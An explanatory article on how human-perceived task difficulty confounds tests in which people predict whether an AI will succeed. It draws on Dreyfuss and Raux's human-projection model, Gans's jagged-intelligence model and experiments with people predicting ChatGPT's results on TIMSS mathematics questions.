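# Human-perceived task difficulty as a confound when people predict AI success

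## Why a correct prediction about an AI may only reflect how hard the task is for people

A success-prediction test measures how well a person can tell in advance which tasks an AI system will get right. The participant reads a task, usually a question with one correct answer, and says whether the system will answer it correctly, or how probable that is. The researcher checks these predictions against the system's results. Researchers use such tests to find out how well people understand the AI systems they rely on, and often take a high score as a sign of understanding. But if a system fails on much the same tasks as people do, a participant can score well just by judging how hard each task is for a person.

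### What participants see and what they answer

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public version of the test, built as a web game about GPT-4, then a leading language model. The player sees a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", along with the correct answer, and enters the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 gets it right.

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version in *It Takes Two to Tango*, with a model that answers questions about images. In their task, called Failure Prediction, participants saw an image and a question about it and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They did not see the model's answer, because they could then have checked it against the image instead of making a prediction.

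In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) had participants solve school mathematics questions. After solving a question, each participant stated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered it correctly, with a small payment for accurate predictions. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that solving the question first gives the participant a signal of its difficulty. The participant therefore makes the prediction with a fresh impression of the question's difficulty and, in most cases, much less information about ChatGPT.

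Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues reason that a person with a good sense of a model's strengths and weaknesses can presumably predict its failures, and that a person who works with an imperfect system needs to know when to trust it. That is plausible, but treating a score on this test as evidence of understanding requires the reverse inference, from good predictions to good understanding. *Micro-entries* (2020), a paper on how to evaluate users' mental models, explicitly makes this inference, stating that people who predict a system's outputs correctly and consistently should have a more complete picture of it. It also concedes that a simple prediction task may not reveal whether they know why the system behaves as it does.

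Correct predictions show that a person understands an AI only if nothing except understanding produces good predictions. One well-known exception is the AI's base rate of success. In a follow-up to the image study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) calculated that a participant who always guessed "correct" would score 58.29%, because the model was right that often. Researchers can subtract this base rate. Human-perceived difficulty is harder to correct for, because predictions based on it vary from item to item, just as predictions based on real knowledge of the system would.

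### Difficulty for people and difficulty for a model

*Human difficulty* is the measured share of people in a specified group who get an item wrong. If 40 out of 100 adults get the capital of Australia wrong, the question's human difficulty is 0.40 for that group. It would be lower for a group of Australians. Dreyfuss and Raux measured human difficulty this way for 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test, which they gave to adults online. They collected an average of 41.5 answers per question, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 92%. With about forty answers, a share near 30% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

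*Perceived difficulty* is how hard an item seems to the person making the prediction, either for themselves or for people in general. Working out a 15% tip on a $64 bill seems easy to a waiter and hard to a diner who last did percentages at school. Perceived difficulty can also be mistaken. An adult who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia finds the question easy and gets it wrong. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) looked at a public dataset in which people classified images and reported their confidence, which the paper uses as a stand-in for perceived difficulty (a term it also applies to AI systems). Among ten images they sampled, three had the same human accuracy but very different confidence ratings, and people disagreed about almost every image. Ten images is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a researcher cannot infer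 how hard an item seems to one person from the group's error rate.

An item's *model difficulty* is the share of repeated attempts at it that a given AI system fails. ChatGPT, for example, became known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". If a system gets this item wrong in 14 of 20 attempts, its model difficulty is 0.70 for that system. The figure may be quite different for a newer version.

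The figure also depends on what counts as a success. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that a task that is hard in one attempt may be much easier when a system gets several. The figure depends on the marking rule too. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems containing a contradiction and asked for a final status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, but 11 of those 12 replies named the flaw and answered a corrected problem before ending with "solved". A marker who reads only the status counts 12 failures, while one who reads the text may count far fewer, so participants need to know the marking rule for their predictions to be meaningful.

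*Difficulty overlap* is the correlation between human difficulty and model difficulty across a set of items, so it isn't defined for a single item. In a fifty-question pub quiz, for example, the overlap is close to 1 if the questions that most teams miss are also the ones the system most often gets wrong. It is close to 0 if the number of teams that miss a question is unrelated to how often the system gets it wrong, and negative if the system fails mainly on questions that the teams get right.

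### Why one attempt is a poor measure of model difficulty

A language model usually produces its answer by random sampling, so it may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore treat the success rate on an item as a probability, *s*, and estimate it as the share of *K* independent attempts that end in the correct answer. Model difficulty is one minus that share. The standard error of the estimate is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*K*). For an item that a system gets right 60% of the time, the standard error is about 0.22 with five attempts and 0.07 with fifty. A single attempt can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, both far from 0.6. Because repeated attempts take more compute with larger models, Lugoloobi and colleagues made fifty attempts per item with their smaller models and only five with the largest.

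How much a single attempt can mislead varies with the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose the causes of faults, ran two models three times over the same cases. The weaker model had mixed results on 32–36% of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in all, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model. On some question sets, most results are the same on every attempt. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the small model Llama 3 was always wrong on 906 of 2,000 exam-style questions and always right on 524, so one attempt would have classified those 1,430 questions correctly. A single attempt would be misleading on the remaining 570, and a researcher cannot tell which those are without repeating the attempts.

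A model's answers can vary between runs even when its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeat runs even at that setting, and lists floating-point effects and unannounced model updates among the sources of variation. Answers can also change when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared each question with five paraphrases and found that, averaged over models, 15–30% of questions drew more than one answer. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, scored models in a way that gives identical answers whenever the same prompt is rerun, then varied the instructions and the order of the answer options. Item difficulty measured with a single combination of instructions and option order had a reliability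 of at most 0.65 for every model, meaning that at most 65% of the differences between items would reappear under another combination.

Noise of this kind makes difficulty overlap look smaller than it is. The standard formula gives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If human difficulty were measured perfectly and model difficulty with a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.40. Averaging four configurations would raise the model reliability to about 0.88.

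Dreyfuss and Raux asked ChatGPT each question once. This is enough to estimate its success rate fairly well over a block of forty questions, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how hard any particular question is for ChatGPT.

### One rule applied to two systems

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, half are easy for people and half are hard. A participant follows a single rule, "the AI fails what people find hard", and predicts success on the 50 easy items and failure on the 50 hard ones. Two systems then take the test. System A gets 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, while System B gets 60% of each.

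| | Easy for people (50 items) | Hard for people (50 items) | System's accuracy | Participant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 45 right, 5 wrong | 15 right, 35 wrong | 60% | 45 + 35 = 80% |
| System B | 30 right, 20 wrong | 30 right, 20 wrong | 60% | 30 + 20 = 50% |

The participant made the same 100 predictions both times and knows equally little about both systems. A researcher who sees only the last column would conclude that the participant understands A fairly well and B not at all. Subtracting the base rate makes the contrast look even more convincing. Always guessing "right" scores 60% with either system, so the participant appears to do 20 points better than that with A and 10 points worse with B.

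A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Write *e* for the system's success rate on the easy items and *h* for its rate on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the rule scores

½*e* + ½(1 − *h*) = ½ + ½(*e* − *h*).

The rule's score depends only on the gap between *e* and *h*. It is 80% for System A, where the gap is 0.6, and 50% for System B, where there is no gap. A system that got 30% of the easy items and 90% of the hard ones right would also be right 60% of the time, but the rule would score 20% on it. The participant affects the score only by choosing the rule.

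Matching systems on overall accuracy therefore does not remove the problem. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people estimated the performance of either an AI agent or another person, and each AI agent's accuracy was within three percentage points of the human figure on every topic. But two agents with the same average can still fail on entirely different questions, as A and B do.

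Interpreting a participant's score also requires repeated attempts at each item, because a single attempt doesn't show how predictable System B's results are. Its 60% could mean that it always gets 60 of the items right and always gets the other 40 wrong, in which case someone who knew it perfectly could score 100%. Or it could have a 60% chance of getting each item right on any attempt. Then the best strategy for yes-or-no predictions is to say "right" every time, and even someone who knew it perfectly would score 60% on average.

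### What "confound" means here

A confound is a third variable that drives both of the things a researcher is trying to connect. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. In a success-prediction test, the researcher wants to attribute a match between a person's predictions and the system's results to the person's knowledge of the system. Human difficulty can produce a match without that knowledge. Items that many people fail tend to seem hard to the participant as well, which makes the participant more likely to predict that the system will fail. Human difficulty also correlates with the system's results when the features that make an item hard for people, such as a long chain of steps or an obscure fact, cause the system to fail too.

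Human difficulty can raise participants' scores only if they use it to make predictions and it is related to the system's failures. Experiments with mathematics questions indicate that people rely on it heavily. If the system's failures were unrelated to human difficulty, as with System B, predicting from it would be no more accurate than a coin toss. For real systems, the strength of this relationship varies by model and subject.

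The participant who scored 80% on System A may have known that A fails on items people find hard. Some participants may have learned this by watching A work, while others would assume it of any system. Both groups make identical predictions on the 100 items, so their scores can't show which participants learned something about A. Telling them apart requires checking whether their predictions change when System B replaces A, which a test with only one system and one ordinary set of items can't do.

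### Predicting success and predicting the exact answer

Some researchers ask participants to predict a model's exact answer, not just whether it will be right. In the Knowledge Prediction task used by Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, participants had to name which of 1,000 possible answers an image model would give. They regard this as a test of deeper understanding, because it depends on the model's tendencies. For example, the model tended to answer "2" when a question began with "How many" and "white" when it asked about a colour. In the 2018 follow-up, the researchers paired questions with random images, many of which had nothing to do with the question. Asking whether the model is right then makes little sense, but participants can still try to predict its answer. Guessing the model's most frequent answer every time would have scored 13.4%, and guessing its most frequent answer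 to each particular question would have scored 31.43%.

How hard a task is for people can still influence their predictions when they are asked for an AI's output rather than whether it will be correct. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants predicted whether a classifier would label an example as forged or authentic. With only two labels, a participant can choose the label they believe is correct if they expect the classifier to succeed, and the other label if they expect it to fail. With 1,000 possible answers, this shortcut works only on items the model gets right, because knowing that people find a question hard is little help in choosing among the 999 wrong answers.

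## Theories of why people judge AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge AI the way they judge other people. People spend their lives predicting how well others will do at things, and they apply the same method to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*, which means treating features that predict human success, such as human difficulty, as if they also predicted AI success. (They used the name "performance anthropomorphism" in an earlier version of their paper.) Their mathematical model describes how people infer ability from results and how they guess which tasks are hard for an AI. Another possible explanation is that people have learned from watching an AI that it fails at tasks people find hard.

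### How one result changes a belief about ability

In the model, a person predicts how well an agent, human or AI, will perform in one field, such as school mathematics. The person believes that the agent has a single level of ability in that field, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The person knows each task's difficulty but not the agent's ability. The agent's chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ.

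Dreyfuss and Raux add a condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, on how much a single result reveals about ability. As tasks get harder, a weak agent's chance of success falls proportionally faster than a strong agent's, so a success becomes better evidence of high ability. Failure is better evidence of low ability on easier tasks, because a strong agent's chance of failure falls proportionally faster than a weak agent's as tasks get easier. For example, a teacher would worry more about a new ten-year-old pupil who can't add 7 and 5 than about one who can't solve an olympiad problem.

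A simple formula with these properties is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be weak (ability θ = 0) or strong (θ = 2). On an easy task (difficulty δ = −2), a weak agent succeeds 88.1% of the time and a strong one 98.2%. On a hard task (δ = 2), a weak agent succeeds 11.9% of the time and a strong one 50%.

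If the agent fails the easy task, the observer can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is weak. A weak agent fails this task 11.9% of the time and a strong one 1.8%, so the probability rises from 50% to 11.9/(11.9 + 1.8), or 87%. After a failure on the hard task, it would rise only to 88.1/(88.1 + 50), or 64%. To predict success on a new task of medium difficulty (δ = 0), the observer can then use the success rates in the table, which are 50% for a weak agent and 88% for a strong one.

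| What the observer sees | Probability that the agent is weak | Probability that the agent is strong | Predicted success on a medium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| Failure on the easy task | 87% | 13% | 55% |
| Failure on the hard task | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Success on the easy task | 47% | 53% | 70% |
| Success on the hard task | 19% | 81% | 81% |

Failure on an easy task lowers the prediction by 14 points, and failure on a hard task lowers it by 5. Success on a hard task raises it by 12 points, but success on an easy task raises it by only 1, because almost any agent would have managed the easy task.

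Lucky guesses weaken part of this pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux took their questions from TIMSS, a school test whose scoring formula allows for guessing, and they cite that formula as one that meets their conditions. For successes, it meets them only up to a certain level of difficulty. If an agent that doesn't know the answer still has a one-in-four chance of choosing it, success on the hard task raises the probability that the agent is strong to 65%, not 81%. Success on an extremely hard task (δ = 6) raises it only to 51%, less than success on the easy task does, because almost everyone who gets such a question right has guessed. In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux limit their condition to the easier part of the difficulty range, where the example's conclusions hold.

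### Why people might assume a single ability

The model depends on people believing that one level of ability determines success across a whole field. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this belief is a natural simplification. Tracking a separate success rate for every kind of task takes effort, and users rarely see enough results to estimate them all. Schools and employers simplify in the same way when they judge a candidate on a short test.

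*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* provides some evidence that people assume AI has a general ability too. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also failed to form a full picture of each agent's strengths and weaknesses. This is less direct evidence that people judge AI by human difficulty, because the finding is about different abilities rather than levels of difficulty within one ability.

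People can engage in human projection even if they think an AI is more capable than a person. Dreyfuss and Raux's model allows people to hold different beliefs about human and AI ability. Someone may think that ChatGPT is far better at mathematics than any of their friends and still expect it to do worse on questions their friends find hard than on easier ones. In the formula, a higher ability θ raises the predicted chance of success on every task, but that chance still falls as difficulty δ rises.

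### How much weight human difficulty gets

People usually know more about what is hard for people than about what is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux express this by making perceived AI difficulty a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 0, the person sees exactly how hard each task is for the AI. At λ = 1, they assume that its difficulty for the AI is the same as its difficulty for people. (Difficulty here is on the same scale as δ, not a share of wrong answers.)

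Suppose that translating a paragraph into Welsh is hard for most people (δ = 2) but easy for a language model (δ = −2), and that a user correctly believes the model to be strong (θ = 2). If the user judges difficulty only by how hard the task is for the model (λ = 0), they predict a 98% chance of success, which is correct. If they judge it only by how hard the task is for people (λ = 1), they predict 50%. With λ = 0.8, perceived difficulty is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, and the user predicts 69%, which is 29 points too low.

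Dreyfuss and Raux show how such a weight could arise from sensible reasoning with poor information. Before learning anything about a task's difficulty for the AI, the person guesses that it equals the task's human difficulty. Their uncertainty about this guess has variance σ_H². They then receive a signal of the true AI difficulty, perhaps from a colleague's remark or a half-remembered news story. The signal is right on average but contains random error with variance σ_s². If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the best way to combine the two pieces of information is to give human difficulty the weight

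λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

and the signal the remaining weight, 1 − λ. Averaging over the random error in the signal then produces the formula for perceived AI difficulty.

If the signal's standard deviation is twice that of the initial guess, λ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, as in the Welsh example. This weight falls towards 0 as the signal becomes more accurate. A person can therefore project heavily without believing that computers think like people, because they have little other information. The derivation explains how strongly people rely on human difficulty but not why they start from it, since Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the initial guess is based on human difficulty.

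### Two predictions, and what happens with more evidence

Dreyfuss and Raux used mathematics questions to test two predictions of the model. One is that people will expect both humans and AI to succeed less often as human difficulty rises. This holds for any λ above 0 when AI difficulty stays the same. But if an AI fails more often on questions that people find hard, a participant who doesn't project would also give lower predictions for those questions. Lower predictions for harder questions are therefore clear evidence of projection only when the AI's results don't follow human difficulty.

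The other prediction is that people will lower their expectations less when an agent fails a task that is hard for humans than when it fails an easy one, and raise them more when it succeeds at a hard task than at an easy one. In the model, this applies to expectations about any other task in the field, whatever the person previously believed about the agent's ability.

Learning in this way misleads people only if the AI's success doesn't vary with human difficulty as a person's would. No value of θ in the formula can produce the hypothetical system's success rates of 30% on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, because every agent the formula describes does better on easy tasks. A person with λ = 1 who sees a very large number of results, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, will settle on the ability that best fits them, which is a θ of about 0.91 if δ is −2 for easy tasks and 2 for hard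 ones. They will then expect 95% success on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, which is wrong by 65 points for each half even though the overall expectation of 60% is correct.

More results of the same kind won't correct the mistake as long as the person keeps to the single-ability model, because that model doesn't allow for an AI that does worse on easy tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux also use this kind of persistent error in a model of how firms adopt AI.

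They also note that nothing in the theory is specific to AI. Their example is a listener who hears a non-native speaker make basic language mistakes and concludes that the speaker is unintelligent or poorly educated. Such mistakes might be informative about a native speaker, but not about someone still learning the language.

### Judging other people by oneself

Psychologists found a similar problem in tests of social insight. In a common test, a judge predicted how another person would fill in a questionnaire, and researchers counted the correct predictions. Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that judges could do well by assuming the other person was like them. A judge who simply gives their own answers will be right whenever the other person resembles them, even if they have noticed nothing about that person. The score reflects real similarity as well as insight, just as a score for predicting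 AI success can reflect overlap between what humans and the AI find difficult, as well as knowledge of the AI.

Later work treated the habit mainly as a bias. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people overestimated how common their own responses were. Participants also judged people who responded differently as more unusual, and thought those responses revealed more about character.

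*Conditional Projection*, by Orhun and Urminsky, examines how people judge someone they already know something about. In one example, a voter in a presidential election knows that her colleague prefers John McCain to Barack Obama. She doesn't know whether he also dislikes Obama, and she may fill that gap with her own opinion of the candidates. A user who knows that an AI is good at mathematics is in a similar position. The user has reason to expect a high success rate but doesn't know which questions the AI will get wrong, and can use their own sense of each question's difficulty to guess.

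Raymond Nickerson's 1999 review of how people estimate what others know describes a process similar to the one behind λ. People start from their own knowledge, then adjust for what they know about the other person. They often adjust too little, so experts tend to overestimate what beginners know. This would explain the starting point that Dreyfuss and Raux assume, because people know from experience how a question feels to answer but must work out or look up how an AI does on it.

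### When projection is a sensible default

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, examined whether people would predict others better if they relied less on their own attitudes, as was usually assumed. Hoch found that people who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to judge correctly which opinions are widespread. Most people hold the more common opinion on most questions, so their own opinion is a useful clue to what others think.

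Suppose that 70% of a town's residents would answer yes to a question. A researcher picks two residents at random and asks one to predict the other's answer. If the first always predicts their own answer, they will be right when both would say yes or both would say no, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, and the predictor needs no information about the other resident. (Someone who knew the town's majority view could score 70% by always predicting yes.)

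The advantage disappears if the other person comes from a sufficiently different group. Write *a* for the share of the predictor's group who would say yes and *b* for the share of the other group. The chance of a correct prediction is then

½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½).

Projection, which means predicting that others will answer as oneself would, is a good default exactly when the target resembles the judge in the relevant respect. For example, people in one town might predict how residents of a second town will answer a yes-or-no question to which 70% of the first town would say yes. If most of the second town would also say yes, projection beats a coin toss. If the second town splits evenly, projection does no better than chance. If only 30% of the second town would say yes, a predictor from the first town is right 42% of the time on average, which is worse than a coin toss.

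For AI, the relevant resemblance is the overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. There is reason to expect some overlap because, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out, developers often train AI systems on data produced by people. A typical user, they add, knows very little about how an AI works or whether a task resembles its training. They write that relying on a familiar guide in those circumstances "could be entirely rational", and they decline to call projection a bias. But they do regard it as a mistake in hindsight when the AI's results turn out to be unrelated to human difficulty.

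A positive correlation between human and AI difficulty justifies some projection from one to the other, but usually not full projection. If the two have the same spread across a set of questions, the best linear estimate of AI difficulty is human difficulty multiplied by the correlation, with both difficulties measured from their averages. With a correlation of 0.3, a question two standard deviations harder than average for people should be only 0.6 standard deviations harder than average for the AI. A user who expects it to be two standard deviations harder is right about the direction but greatly overestimates the size of the effect.

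Projection also saves time. Dreyfuss and Raux compare it with a method that ignores human difficulty and updates beliefs task by task from the AI's results. That method would avoid the errors people make when they wrongly assume that human and AI difficulty are alike, but a user might need many more observations before it became useful, and might put off using a helpful AI in the meantime. Which method is better depends on how much human and AI difficulty actually overlap and how much experience the user will get.

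### Artificial jagged intelligence

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) starts from the AI's uneven performance rather than people's habits of judgement. The title adapts AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for systems that do very well on one task and fail on another that looks much the same. Gans's model doesn't include how hard tasks are for humans. Its users know roughly how good the AI is overall, but not where it is reliable.

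Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, averaging *k* per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between. (Gans writes this density as λ, which is unrelated to the degree of projection.) The correct answer varies irregularly along the line, so the AI's estimates get worse further from the known points. For a task between two known points, at distance *u* from one and *v* from the other, the expected squared error is *uv*/(*u* + *v*). This error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two.

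Users meet the AI's weak regions more often than a simple average would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected squared error is 1/(3*k*), twice what the average gap would imply. Doubling the number of points halves the gaps but leaves the AI just as uneven in relative terms, so a better AI can still fail in surprising places.

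How much this matters to a user depends on whether they can see how reliable the AI is on each task. In Gans's model, the benefit of using the AI on a task is 1 − (expected squared error / *q*), where *q* is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. A "blind" user has to accept the AI's answers on every task or on none, and should accept them only if *q* is at least 1/(3*k*). A "calibrated" user can see the AI's reliability and uses it only on tasks where that is worthwhile. When *q* is exactly 1/(3*k*), the blind user gains nothing on average, while the calibrated user gains about 0.34 per task by Gans's formula. An AI that never erred would give a gain of 1 per task.

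Gans also considers a user who sees a noisy signal of the AI's reliability on each task, much like the signal in Dreyfuss and Raux's derivation of λ. As that signal gets worse, Gans's user increasingly relies on the AI's average reliability and treats all tasks alike, while Dreyfuss and Raux's user relies on human difficulty and keeps making confident but possibly false distinctions between tasks.

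The models also differ in what a user should learn from a single failure. If one ability determines performance across a whole field, failure on an easy task should lower the user's expectations for every task in that field. In Gans's model, once the user knows the average density of known points, a failure should lower expectations only for similar tasks. The user has to learn from experience where the AI is reliable. Gans shows that this is slow, even for an efficient learner, when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

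The two theories are compatible, because Gans describes the AI's pattern of errors and Dreyfuss and Raux describe what people expect that pattern to be. Gans mentions that the density of known points could vary across regions. If it were highest around tasks that people find easy, human difficulty would roughly predict the AI's reliability, and people who judge AI by human difficulty would have a head start in learning where it is reliable. If density were unrelated to human difficulty, they would first have to unlearn that assumption.

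## Experiments in which people predicted success on mathematics questions

In December 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested their theory online, using school mathematics questions. One group of 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT had answered each question correctly, and a separate group of 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person had. The experiment also needed good measures of how well people and ChatGPT did on the questions. Participants might expect ChatGPT to do worse on questions that more people get wrong, but this would be clear evidence of human projection only if ChatGPT did no worse on those questions.

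### The questions and who got them right

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS (the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study), an international test for school pupils. Of these questions, 29% came from the fourth-grade test, 58% from the eighth-grade test and 13% from the high-school test. The researchers left out questions with charts or drawings because ChatGPT couldn't yet read images.

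Many of the questions were not online, and the researchers got them directly from the IEA, the organisation behind TIMSS. ChatGPT can't have memorised the answers to those, but some of the others may have been in its training data. A system that has memorised answers can get hard questions right as often as easy ones, so memorisation could have made ChatGPT's results look less related to human difficulty than they would be on new questions.

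To measure human difficulty, the researchers tested adults on the survey platform Prolific instead of using pupils' results. Each adult answered 30 questions, shown as images so that nobody could paste the text into a search engine or ChatGPT. Including answers from participants in the prediction experiment, each question received between 24 and 164 answers, with a median of 34. On average, 70% of people answered a question correctly. The figure was about 95% for the easiest tenth of questions and 21% for the hardest tenth. On 29 questions, more than 75% of people were wrong, which is worse than guessing among four options. TIMSS deliberately includes plausible wrong answers.

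ChatGPT's results describe only the version available in August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave it each question once, in a separate prompt, and marked only its final choice. It got just over 82% right and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for humans.

### How participants made their predictions

Each participant saw ten questions on one screen, two of them from the high-school test. For each question, they gave their own answer, then estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or a random person, had answered correctly. They later did the same for an eleventh question, which was always one of the ten hardest. This produced 10,021 predictions about ChatGPT and 2,442 about people.

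Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned how hard a question was for people. Participants in the ChatGPT group first watched short animations of it writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle. The other group read a description of the people who had taken the test.

Participants earned 5 cents for each question they solved and could win 10 cents for each prediction. Dreyfuss and Raux used a binarised scoring rule, under which a more accurate prediction gives a better chance of winning the 10 cents. In the usual version of this rule, the chance of winning is one minus the squared error. A participant who predicts an 80% chance that ChatGPT is right wins with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96% if it was right and 1 − 0.8² = 36% if it was wrong. Participants have the best overall chance of winning if they report what they believe, but someone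 who believes the chance is 95% and enters 100% loses only a fortieth of a cent on average.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* offered participants larger rewards, up to $2, for accurate estimates of performance. Dreyfuss and Raux kept their payments small so that they could afford a large sample, and they cite research in which very large payments did little to reduce errors in how people update their beliefs.

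### Predictions fell with human difficulty in both groups

On average, participants predicted a success rate of 80% for ChatGPT, close to its true rate, and 64% for a random person. But they expected ChatGPT to fail more often on the questions that people find hard. Their predictions fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest for ChatGPT, and from about 85% to 30% for people.

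Dreyfuss and Raux fitted a regression line to each set of predictions. Each extra percentage point of human difficulty lowered the prediction by 0.32 points for ChatGPT (standard error 0.01) and by 0.67 points for a person (standard error 0.02). Human difficulty explained about 12% of the variation in predictions for ChatGPT and 39% for people.

The slopes hardly changed when the researchers compared predictions only within each participant, so the fall doesn't come from pessimistic participants happening to get harder questions. But accounting for differences between participants greatly raised the explained variation, to 44% for predictions about ChatGPT and 60% for predictions about people. In the ChatGPT group, predictions depended more on who made them than on how hard the question was for people, because participants disagreed widely about how good ChatGPT was overall.

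### Comparing the predictions with ChatGPT's results

The regression of ChatGPT's own results on human difficulty has a slope of −0.001, which is in different units from the −0.32 for predictions. Predictions run from 0 to 100, while ChatGPT's result on a question is either 0 or 1, so comparing the slopes directly would make participants' expectations look 300 times too steep. The regression's constant, 0.849, confirms the 0-to-1 scale, because it is the expected result on a question that nobody gets wrong and only makes sense as a success rate of 84.9%. In percentage points, the slope for ChatGPT's results is about −0.1.

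The rounded slope of −0.001 could stand for anything from −0.0005 to −0.0015. But a regression line always passes through the averages of both variables, which narrows the range. This line starts at 84.9% and must reach ChatGPT's average, between 82% and 83%, at the average difficulty of 30.3, so it falls by between 0.06 and 0.10 percentage points for each point of difficulty.

| | Change per point of human difficulty | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
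|---|---|---|---|
| People's actual success | −1.00 (by definition) | about 95% | about 21% |
| Predictions about people | −0.67 | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predictions about ChatGPT | −0.32 | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success (from the fitted line) | −0.06 to −0.10 | about 84% | about 79% |

In the same units, participants' predictions about ChatGPT fell three to five times as steeply as its results as the questions got harder. They overestimated its results by about 6 points on the easiest questions and underestimated them by about 14 on the hardest. Participants who predicted people's results instead expected a smaller difference between easy and hard questions than there was.

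Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's performance as uncorrelated with human difficulty, which is slightly too strong. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results (R² = 0.002), which corresponds to a difficulty overlap of about 0.045. With 414 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.14. The corresponding interval for the slope runs from slightly above zero to about −0.25. ChatGPT may therefore have done somewhat worse on questions that people find hard, but probably not by as much as participants expected.

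Asking ChatGPT each question only once doesn't bias the slope, because random variation in its answers cancels out across questions. It does make the correlation look smaller. If only half of the variation between questions reappeared on a second attempt, the correlation would rise to about 0.06, with an upper limit of about 0.20, which is still weak.

The appendix also gives results for GPT-4 and for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4's slope was again about −0.1 points, but it started much higher, at 98%. Bard's slope was about −0.3. Participants who used their ChatGPT slope to predict Bard's results would have been about right, even if they knew no more about Bard than about ChatGPT.

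### How a single success or failure changed predictions

The second part of the experiment tested what people learn from one result. Each participant predicted how ChatGPT (or a person) had done on one of the ten hardest questions. They then saw ChatGPT's (or the person's) answer to a different question, either very easy or very hard for people, and whether that answer was correct. After that, they predicted the result on the first question again. This part had 809 participants for ChatGPT and 231 for a person.

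For this part, Raux preregistered the theory's prediction that a success should raise expectations more, and a failure should lower them less, when the revealed question is harder. In both cases, the change in a participant's prediction should be more positive for harder questions. The table gives the size of this effect in percentage points per point of human difficulty, with standard errors in brackets.

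| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about people | 0.205 (0.052) | 0.159 (0.048) |
| Predictions about ChatGPT | 0.164 (0.028) | 0.076 (0.031) |

All four effects go in the expected direction. When participants saw a success, the average difficulty was 7.1 for easy questions and 87.3 for hard ones. Multiplying that difference by 0.164 shows that a success on a hard question raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. For failures, the average difficulties were 9.1 and 77.0, and a failure on an easy question lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For expectations of people, the differences were about 16 points for successes and 11 for failures.

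The results for successes have a simpler possible explanation. Participants always made predictions about a hard question, so they may have reasoned that an AI that can answer one hard question can probably answer another, which doesn't require any belief about general ability. The results for failures are harder to explain that way. If people only generalised between similar questions, failing a hard question should have lowered expectations for another hard question more than failing an easy one did. The opposite happened, as the theory predicts. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that both processes may be at work, reinforcing each other after a success and partly cancelling out after a failure, which would explain why failures have a smaller effect.

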